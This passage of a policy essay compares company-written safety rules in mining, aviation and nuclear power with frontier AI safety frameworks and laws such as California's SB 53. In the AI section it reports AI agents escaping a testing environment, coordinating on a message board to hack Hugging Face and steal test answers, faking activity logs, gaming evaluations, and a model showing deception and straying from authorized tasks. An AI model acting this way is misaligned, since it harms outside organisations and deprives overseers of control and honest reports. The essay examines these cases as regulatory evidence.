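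Massey's roof plan required two rows of extra supports in a tunnel beside the coal face, but the company installed only one. Part of the roof fell and restricted the flow of air, which let methane build up. A cutting machine with worn bits then struck sandstone and probably ignited the gas. The machine was missing seven water sprays that should have cooled the hot rock. The small methane explosion set off coal dust that the company had allowed to accumulate throughout the mine.

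The company had therefore broken a rule that it wrote, and the breach contributed to the disaster. It had also broken government rules, such as the requirement to spread crushed rock over coal dust so that it can't burn. MSHA concluded that Massey's managers valued production over safety. They seem to have cared little about either kind of rule, and writing the roof plan evidently did not make them more careful to follow it.

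The company also hid safety problems from inspectors. Guards at the surface illegally warned miners underground when inspectors arrived, and the miners fixed or hid hazards before the inspectors reached them. Managers kept two sets of books. They recorded some hazards only in internal production records, which inspectors and miners could not see, and left them out of the safety records the law required. MSHA later found that the mine had twice as many accidents in 2009 as the company had reported.

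Miners could have reported all this to MSHA's anonymous hotline, and the law protects people who use it. But the hotline received no complaints about conditions underground at the mine for about four years before the explosion. Witnesses said managers had threatened people who raised safety problems. When one foreman stopped production to fix the ventilation, someone overheard the mine company's president threaten to "get rid of every one of you". The miners who examined the mine before each shift also felt pressure not to record hazards. Braithwaite had found that such examiners regularly recorded serious violations, but at Upper Big Branch they could not rely on managers to let them do so.

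The company also gamed the dust rules. Regulators had lowered the mine's limit for breathable dust because the dust contained silica, which damages the lungs. The company got the ordinary limit back by replacing a mining machine, which made the area a new unit under MSHA's procedures at the time, although the miners were still breathing the same kind of dust.

### What the inspectors did with their powers

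MSHA inspectors cited Upper Big Branch for 684 violations in the 18 months before the explosion, according to the agency's review of its own work (MSHA 2012). In the 2009 fiscal year, the mine received more citations and orders than any other American mine for "unwarrantable failure" to comply, which is more serious than an ordinary violation. The proposed fines exceeded $1.3 million but averaged only about $1,900 per violation, which may have been cheaper than stopping production.

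The agency had stronger sanctions that it did not use. Its local office failed to refer eight violations that might have qualified as "flagrant", a category that carries much larger fines. It also lacked the staff to investigate six cases in which managers might have knowingly broken the law. An error in a computer program kept the mine off a list of potential repeat offenders. After the agency had approved the requirement for the supports in the tunnel, inspectors walked through it four times without noticing that they were missing. The most experienced lead inspector at the mine had worked for MSHA for just over four years.

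MSHA reviewed the plans critically, approving 37 of the 75 changes proposed to the ventilation plan in those 18 months and rejecting 24. Massey's engineers apparently relied on government specialists to find the mistakes in their drafts, so the government helped write the rules. A company that relies on the regulator to correct its plan is unlikely to understand the plan well or feel much commitment to it.

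Those specialists still missed important weaknesses, so the rules were too weak as well as poorly followed. After methane burst from the floor of the mine in 2004, MSHA's engineers recommended ways to deal with it. Nobody added them to the ventilation plan, and by 2009 the officials who remembered the incident had changed jobs. The local office also approved the roof plan without checking whether the coal pillars would be strong enough to keep the air passages open.

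MSHA's reviewers found no evidence that the agency's failings caused the explosion, but they were judging their colleagues. In 2015, a jury convicted Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, and he spent a year in prison. Upper Big Branch was an extreme case and can't show how most mines treat their plans. But it shows that one company can evade almost every safeguard in a system of approved plans for years, and that inspectors can record hundreds of violations without preventing a disaster.

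### Why the same rules work at one mine and not another

A good safety plan written at headquarters may have little effect at individual mines. In *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair studied mining companies that had adopted company-wide safety systems. Mines within the same company interpreted and applied the same system differently, and safety varied with how much workers and managers trusted each other.

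Distrust particularly harms reporting. Gunningham and Sinclair, in *A Cluster of Mistrust*, cite the investigation of a 2006 rockfall at Tasmania's Beaconsfield gold mine. The investigation found that mistrust had undermined reporting and responses to danger before the accident. A worker who expects punishment for mentioning a cracked roof will probably keep quiet, and the safety system will have no record of the crack.

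These are case studies, and trust may be partly a result of safety, since workers have good reason to trust managers who fix hazards. But the studies suggest that miners, like the production manager Braithwaite met in Guatemala, may treat people at their own headquarters as outsiders.

Tougher enforcement may not solve this. After a disaster in New South Wales, Australia, political pressure led the state's mine inspectors to abandon persuasion for a much harsher approach. *Regulation and the role of trust* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009) found that persuasion could lead to capture, but that the harsher approach could be just as counterproductive. Inspectors depend on frequent contact with the people they regulate, who may stop telling them things if every conversation could lead to a prosecution.

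### Boeing employees who checked Boeing's work

Aviation tests a different part of Braithwaite's scheme, because manufacturers do much of the checking but don't write the rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety standards for new American aircraft and authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to certify on its behalf that a design meets them.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after takeoff and killed 189 people, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after six minutes and killed 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

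Investigators for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that Boeing had made faulty assumptions about MCAS, pressured its employees to keep production on schedule, and concealed crucial information from the FAA, its customers and pilots. The employees who certified the aircraft for the FAA had a conflict of interest because Boeing paid them. The auditors in Gujarat had the same conflict because the plants they checked paid them.

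Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. With Boeing's own engineers on site, the FAA should have learned more, as Braithwaite expected regulators would from company inspectors. But this works only if such employees can report to the regulator without fear of their managers.

Delegation alone can't explain the crashes, since the FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer. The case is also weak evidence about rules that companies help write. If anything, it suggests that a government that controls the standards can still lose control of how companies apply them.

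### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation also has one of the best-known systems for getting people to report safety problems voluntarily. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

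The government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that such warnings would reach everyone. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and warns the FAA and the industry about hazards. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally does not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Many airlines also have their own programs, in which the airline, the FAA and usually a union review employees' reports together and agree on what to do.

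Aviation's voluntary reporting programs give people a reason to reveal mistakes that an inspector would probably never see. A pilot can report to NASA without asking the airline, whereas certification of the 737 MAX depended on employees whose managers wanted the aircraft approved quickly. American pilots used NASA's system to raise concerns about the MAX in late 2018, after the first crash, and some complained that its manuals did not adequately explain the MCAS flight-control software. The second crash happened a few months later, so even a good warning achieves little if nobody with authority acts on it.

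The number of accidents such programs prevent is hard to measure, because a rise in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to speak up. The protection also suits honest mistakes by individuals much better than deliberate evasion by a company, and a waived fine would not have persuaded Massey's managers to report their second set of books.

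### Conditions behind the better results

The more successful arrangements all gave regulators or inspectors information that a company's managers did not control. INPO sends in people who run other reactors, Norwegian safety representatives answer to the workers who elected them, and pilots can report directly to NASA. At Upper Big Branch and Boeing, managers had much more control over what the government learned. Formal channels did not prevent this at Upper Big Branch, where miners had a hotline and legal protection but were too frightened to use them.

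A regulator also has to be able and willing to stop operations. HSE got improvements because operators needed its acceptance, and Peach Bottom's management changed only after the NRC had shut the plant. MSHA had strong powers too, but it used the weaker ones hundreds of times and left several of the stronger ones unused. Regulators need skilled staff as well. Hopkins argues that many companies analyze their hazards properly only when a competent, independent and well-funded regulator judges the results.

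None of these conditions depends on who wrote the rule, and an agency could create them for imposed rules too. The record therefore supports a modest version of the fourth premise, that firms can write safety rules in dangerous industries without disaster if outsiders check them closely. It doesn't show that firms evade those rules less because they wrote them.

Even the modest version relies on hindsight. Peach Bottom would have looked like a success in 1984 to anyone who had not seen INPO's confidential findings, and other plants may have had problems that never caused an accident. Any list of what successful regimes have in common may therefore be based partly on regimes that were only lucky.

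A regime's effect is also hard to separate from everything else that improved safety. Nuclear plants, oil platforms and aircraft all got better equipment over the same decades, and their operators learned from earlier accidents. Disasters often bring new rules, a stronger regulator and a frightened industry at once, as happened after Three Mile Island and Piper Alpha. Governments also tend to introduce these reforms after an unusually bad period, so the following years would probably have looked better even if the reforms had achieved nothing.

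## Who wrote the rules for frontier AI developers, and how the firms have kept them

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have written most of the detailed safety rules that apply to them. The best-known developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have each published a frontier safety framework that covers severe dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

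At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Twelve companies had done so by the time Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Lawmakers have since based some of their rules on these documents. But the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary.

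| Arrangement | Who wrote the rules | Who must approve a company's framework | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments | Each company | Nobody outside the company | The company and any outsiders it invites | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The companies and the White House | Nobody | Internal and outside auditors, who report to the company's board | None |
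| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, after consultation; each company then writes a framework | Nobody, but the EU's AI Office receives it | The company and the AI Office | Fines for breaching the EU's AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature; each company then writes a framework | Nobody | The company; the state receives reports of some incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
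| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | The legislature; each company then writes a framework | Nobody | The company; the state receives reports of some incidents | Civil penalties |
| US pre-release access | The federal government | Not applicable | The federal government, if the company agrees | None in the order that set it up |
| US export controls | The federal government | Not applicable | The federal government | Orders to cut off access to a model, and penalties for disobeying |

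None of these arrangements includes the approval step in Braithwaite's model of enforced self-regulation. California's is otherwise the closest to the model, because the state can punish a company for breaking a rule the company wrote.

The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements and on powers that Congress created for other purposes. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary system giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 9, Anthropic launched the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, the government used export controls to order the company to suspend foreigners' access to them (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Anthropic withdrew both models until July 1. Lawfare, a legal publication, has called the result a licensing system in practice.

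The export order shows that the government can stop a model within days under a rule that no developer helped write. But it was not a penalty for breaking a safety rule, so it is not evidence of how well companies follow such rules.

In September 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, they promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Some signatories were already taking these steps or had promised to, so full compliance might change little, as with the treaties that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom studied.

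### How the European and Californian rules took shape

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable models. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how in much more detail. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they obey the Act, while others have to show equivalent compliance another way.

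Independent experts chosen by the European Commission drafted the code. AI companies, academics and campaign groups commented on several drafts, and the experts also held separate workshops with the companies. The companies had a formal say but did not control the text, so the process was closer to consultation than to negotiated rulemaking.

Each signatory must then write its own safety framework, which has to define levels of risk by what a model can measurably do and include at least one level that no current model has reached. The company must also estimate when it might build a model that exceeds the highest level. It must report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, and incidents that seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure within two. These are minimum requirements of the kind Braithwaite wanted legislatures to set, although a company can avoid them by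 not signing.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond what the Act required. Meta had the same chance to comment as its competitors, so consultation alone was not enough to make it accept the code. But refusing openly is legal and doesn't show that Meta would evade the Act.

In California, companies and their trade associations lobbied elected lawmakers. The state's first bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The next year, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which became law in September 2025.

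Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 further before they passed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes and says they were meant to address opponents' concerns. San Francisco Public Press reports another change, concerning theft of a model's "weights", the numbers that determine how it works.

| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
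| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue at which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Theft or tampering with model weights | Company must report it if it could create a safety risk | Company must report it only if someone dies or is injured |
| Risks from models the company uses internally | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries for the state |

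Some of these changes are defensible, such as the higher revenue threshold, which spares smaller companies that may struggle to pay for compliance staff. But dropping the audits and cutting the penalty weakened the law for the largest developers too. Anthropic supported the bill as the committee described it. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it, and OpenAI had also lobbied against it.

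### A law that enforces whatever the company wrote

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most strictly to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each of these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reducing that risk and using outside assessors. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

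The law lets the company choose its own approach. A similar law for the gas plant would require it to publish and follow a policy on gas alarms, but would leave the number of alarms up to the plant. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, summed up the requirement as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can owe up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. Each violation would cost a company at the revenue threshold at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and would cost the largest developers a much smaller share.

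No official can reject an AI developer's framework for being too weak, whereas the company at the Upper Big Branch mine could not lawfully change its ventilation plan without federal approval.

A developer in California can change its framework whenever it likes, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The wording appears to let a company act on the new version up to a month before telling the public. A company that wants to avoid an expensive safeguard can therefore usually change its rule instead of breaking it.

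SB 53 also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A company that promises to delay a release until an outside laboratory has tested the model can be fined for going ahead early, but it is almost impossible to show that a company broke a promise to "consider" outside testing "as appropriate". Most frameworks are older than the law, so it can't be the original cause of their vagueness, but it does nothing to discourage vague wording.

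### What the companies promised

Stelling and her colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The frameworks did best on procedures for deciding whether to release a model, where ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50%. They did much worse on the parts that would let an outsider tell whether a decision was right:

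- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them.
- Nine companies scored zero on looking for dangers that nobody had identified in advance.
- Seven scored zero on internal audits.
- All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.
- The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

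Final decisions usually rest with senior managers. OpenAI's framework makes its leaders responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept any risk that remains after safeguards. Its board can reverse those decisions, and the board's safety committee can review them. Most of the companies provide less oversight than this. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an executive, make the final decisions.

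The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promises, so low scores don't prove that the companies are careless. The scoring also required judgment, and the benchmark came from earlier work by some of the same researchers. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods, and nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks.

However, Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying the best existing commitment on each criterion. The gap was widest for governance measures, such as a risk officer or board committee, for which banks and nuclear operators already have well-tested models that AI developers could copy.

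The frameworks have low or unknown stringency in the formula for comparing rules. A company could keep every promise in a typical framework and still leave much of the risk in place. Compliance rates would also be hard to calculate, because outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept a promise. Stelling and colleagues note that even the legal meaning of a violation under SB 53 is unclear.

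### Rewriting a rule instead of breaking it

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. In several places, the new wording demanded less.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts would test its safeguards | It "may" give vetted outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | It would notify law enforcement "immediately" | It "may notify" law enforcement |
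| Google DeepMind | One threshold was a model that substantially sped up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | The threshold was a substantial speed-up from "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | It would update a model's safety case as tests and threats changed | It "may" update the safety case if monitoring showed a need |
| Google DeepMind | No provision about competitors' risks | It could justify a release by how little risk the model added compared with competitors' models |

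Neither company clearly justified these changes. OpenAI also dropped a commitment, made in an early version of its framework, to a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk.

Anthropic made a bigger change when version 3 of its framework removed its commitments to pause if it could not make its models safe enough, whatever its competitors did. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic published extensive reasons, so outsiders could at least argue with them, but publishing reasons did not make up for removing the commitments.

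These changes were not breaches, because a company that follows its new framework is complying even if the same conduct would have violated the old one. Rewriting a framework is not necessarily gaming either, since a company can honestly conclude that its first attempt was a mistake. Workers in Vietnam became safer, for example, when the labor ministry loosened a rule by dropping its requirement for water-based fire extinguishers.

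The test for better and weaker law applies here too. Replacing a numerical threshold with "historical rates" makes the rule harder to check and has no obvious safety benefit. Dropping the pause commitment is harder to judge. If one company stopped while less careful competitors carried on, the world might not be much safer. But if competitors would have stopped too, or if the company's own model was the main danger, dropping the commitment made the rule weaker.

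Some companies had tied their standards to competitors' behavior even without a rewrite. In the version of its standards that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic said it might require weaker safeguards if a competitor without equivalent protection had already created most of the risk. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely" make a threat possible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But if every company measures itself against the others, one company lowering its standards can lead the rest to do the same.

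A change to a company's safety framework is most suspicious when it comes just before the company releases a model that the old version would have held back. Stelling and colleagues warn that unexplained changes matter most at such moments, but their comparison can't show why xAI or Google DeepMind changed its wording. Finding out would require internal records of what each company knew about its next model when it revised its framework.

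### The first alleged breach of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and within about six weeks the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking it by the way it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework required special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

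OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework's wording did not look ambiguous to him.

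Even on OpenAI's reading, the decision depended on how long the model could work independently. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the world in completing tasks by itself.

Braithwaite expected rules that firms wrote for themselves to be specific and easy for those firms to understand. In this case, OpenAI said its own rule was unclear, and the dispute was mostly about what the rule meant. An agency with the power to approve the framework might have asked about the wording before OpenAI had to apply it to a model.

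The dispute also shows how hard it is to classify evasion of a self-written rule. OpenAI complied if it read its framework correctly, and broke the rule, perhaps in good faith, if it did not. It would be gaming if the company had left the wording open so that it could later choose the less demanding meaning, but the public evidence doesn't establish that. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

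### An attack that the company did not have to report

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) found a message board where they could coordinate, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

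A state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. A company must also report when a model deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether a hacking test counts as a test designed to provoke deception.

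OpenAI therefore does not seem to have broken the reporting rule, although its models had hacked another company. The case is a little like the Deepwater Horizon disaster, before which federal rules on cementing were missing, because a count of violations would not have shown the danger in either case. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, though he wrote that bill and has an interest in saying so.

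Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Companies must summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally, but these summaries are confidential. The public can't tell a company with nothing to report from one that has failed to report.

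In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state brought its claims under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Both laws apply to many kinds of business, and neither depends on what OpenAI promised in its framework. Bonta alleges in the complaint that agents escaped OpenAI's control more than 80 times during testing, and says the company itself gave the state that figure. The state wants up to $2,500 for each violation it proves, plus court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct.

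No court has ruled on the case. OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their own models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. These disclosures make OpenAI look less unusual, but they also suggest that the rules these companies wrote for themselves did not reliably contain their models.

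The agents in the attack were trying to pass a test without doing the task it was meant to measure. Such gaming can harm the company as well as cast suspicion on it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to behave differently during a test. By contrast, an AI developer could sincerely follow its framework and still approve a dangerous model because its test results were misleading.

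### Companies that held back

Developers have also delayed their own work for safety reasons, which is evidence that their frameworks are not only for show. In August 2026, OpenAI said a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company paused some internal work on the model until it could put stronger security in place. OpenAI said its tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

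The next month, OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that the model had failed to meet the company's safety standards in internal tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

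Shelving a finished model is expensive, and no agency had ordered OpenAI to do it. The legitimacy mechanism predicts this kind of conduct, since the company followed a standard it had written when breaking it would have been profitable. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies also released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

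But OpenAI was under strong outside pressure to be careful in September 2026. Its models had just attacked another company, the attorney general was investigating, members of Congress were demanding records, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slowdown. A company with no commitment to its framework might have delayed the model too. To separate the effect of commitment from that of outside pressure, researchers would need cases in which a company held back a model before any scandal, as well as cases in which a company should have held one back but didn't. Companies have much more reason to publicize the first kind of case than the second.

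### Outside reviewers and the limits companies set

After the attack, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate what its agents had done. Much of what the public knows about the agents' secret messages and faked logs comes from their report. But the investigators could examine only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to study how effective the company's safeguards had been, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

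Reviewers working under these terms can learn a lot about the models but very little about the managers. Peer inspectors at American nuclear plants also keep their findings confidential, but they judge the managers and have the backing of a regulator that can close the plant.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. In October, METR said Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had also shown METR examples that it left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

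Anthropic deserves some credit for giving a critic access to unflattering material. The review shows why outsiders can't judge compliance from published documents alone. In Gujarat, the auditors' reports looked excellent, and their inaccuracies emerged only when someone else repeated the measurements.

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Auditors will have to register with the state from 2029, and they can't audit their own earlier work or take a job if a financial or other interest would be likely to impair their objectivity (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, 2026). Governor Newsom later ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

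These rules address part of the problem seen in Gujarat, but they do not require developers to have an audit, so a company that expects a bad result can choose not to have one. One of the laws offers an incentive, since an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability if its AI causes harm, but this may appeal most to companies that already expect to do well.

### What developers ask lawmakers for

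In August 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once lobbied against. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The proposal addressed a real gap in the law, because the attack had happened during testing.

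Darren Kimura, the chief executive of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had warned a year earlier that young companies often can't afford such costs. Kimura added that the protections might be necessary anyway. Industry input can therefore make a rule stricter if the rule hurts competitors more than the firm proposing it. A regulator would have to judge the proposal by how much risk it removes, whatever OpenAI's motive.

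Anthropic has drawn the opposite criticism. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough."

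The reply addressed the state laws but not the high standard for blocking a model. If the main danger is an unprecedented catastrophe, the government may struggle to show a court that one is imminent until it is too late to prevent it. A developer could obey such a law and still release a model that most independent experts considered too dangerous.

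## Whether the findings carry over to a few firms with catastrophic risks

No experiment has compared AI developers that helped write a safety rule with developers that had one imposed on them. The fifth premise, that the case for co-design also holds for frontier AI, therefore rests on evidence from other industries. Some of the differences between frontier AI and those industries favor co-design, and others count against it.

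### A handful of firms

Regulators can watch a few large companies more easily than thousands of small ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that governments can concentrate on the 5 to 10 biggest companies, because training the most capable models takes enormous data centers and scarce chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each item on the international list of controlled nuclear exports has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

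Governments can know where a developer's data centers are without knowing what happens inside them. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face announced the break-in before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Having only a few firms may also make their promises to each other more effective. In the experiments that Markussen and Tyran reviewed, choosing a rule increased cooperation much more in groups of two or four than in groups of ten. Like the players in those experiments, and unlike many chemical plants, each AI developer gains when its competitors follow a costly rule. However, a developer can't easily see whether a competitor has run its safety tests properly, so it may stop believing the competitor's promises.

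Having only a few firms also gives each one more power over its regulator. The Australian survey that Ayres and Braithwaite cited found that agencies were less willing to prosecute when they oversaw few companies in a single industry. A government that suspended one of five AI developers would lose a large part of the country's AI capacity, so the developer could expect the government to hesitate.

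### Shared reputation and the race

American nuclear utilities inspect each other through INPO partly because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. AI developers have some of the same reason to cooperate. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress proposed bills that would bind other developers as well as OpenAI.

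A shared reputation can also lead firms to help each other hide problems. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes how the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer of its reactor. Damning information about both companies began to come out, and they abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. The settlement protected the industry's reputation without making reactors safer.

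Newcomers do not always join INPO, even when they share a reputation with its members. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a federal program for new reactor designs had joined INPO's program for suppliers. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early for us to fully commit". These startups would suffer from another company's accident as much as the utilities would, but most had never built a reactor and were more likely to see INPO as red tape. In July 2026, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as a full member (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026).

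AI developers are also racing each other, which nuclear utilities mostly are not. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that developers who spend more on safety release their models later, lose customers and may lose the investors they need to pay for the next model. Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its framework, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

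The race between developers is a strong reason not to rely on voluntary promises, but a weaker reason to reject co-designed rules that bind every developer. Such rules might even let developers be as careful as they say they want to be. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. But a company gives nothing up by calling for a general slowdown, so these statements don't show whether the developers would write a rule that stopped one of them from releasing a finished model.

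### Knowledge, speed and who gets hurt

Developers know far more about their models than governments do, which is probably the best reason to involve them in writing the rules. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out that developers employ many of the world's leading AI safety researchers, pay them much more than other research institutions can, and can give them unrestricted access to the models. Schuett and colleagues argue that regulators need less expertise if developers propose the safety measures, because judging a measure is much easier than designing one.

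That is true of some measures, such as a lock on a server room. But German bank supervisors also only had to judge what the banks proposed, and they approved models that underestimated risk for five years. A developer's argument that its model won't help anyone build a weapon may be even harder to judge, because there is no equivalent of the loan defaults that eventually exposed the banks' errors.

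Rules on AI also go out of date quickly. Thomas notes that rules written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial changes for GPT-4. Developers can revise their own rules faster than a legislature can, but xAI and Google DeepMind used that freedom to weaken some of theirs. Fast change is a reason to keep technical details out of statutes, but not necessarily to have developers write them, since a government agency with enough staff could also keep them up to date.

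The people at risk from an AI catastrophe are mostly outside the company that develops the model, which counts against co-design. Owners of small factories in Vietnam could themselves die in a chemical fire, and the American chemical industry's code seems to have done more about accidents that hurt workers than about pollution. A pandemic engineered with a model's help would mostly kill people with no connection to the model's developer. The developer's staff might die too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful, but each company may believe that stopping would only let a less careful competitor develop the same technology first.

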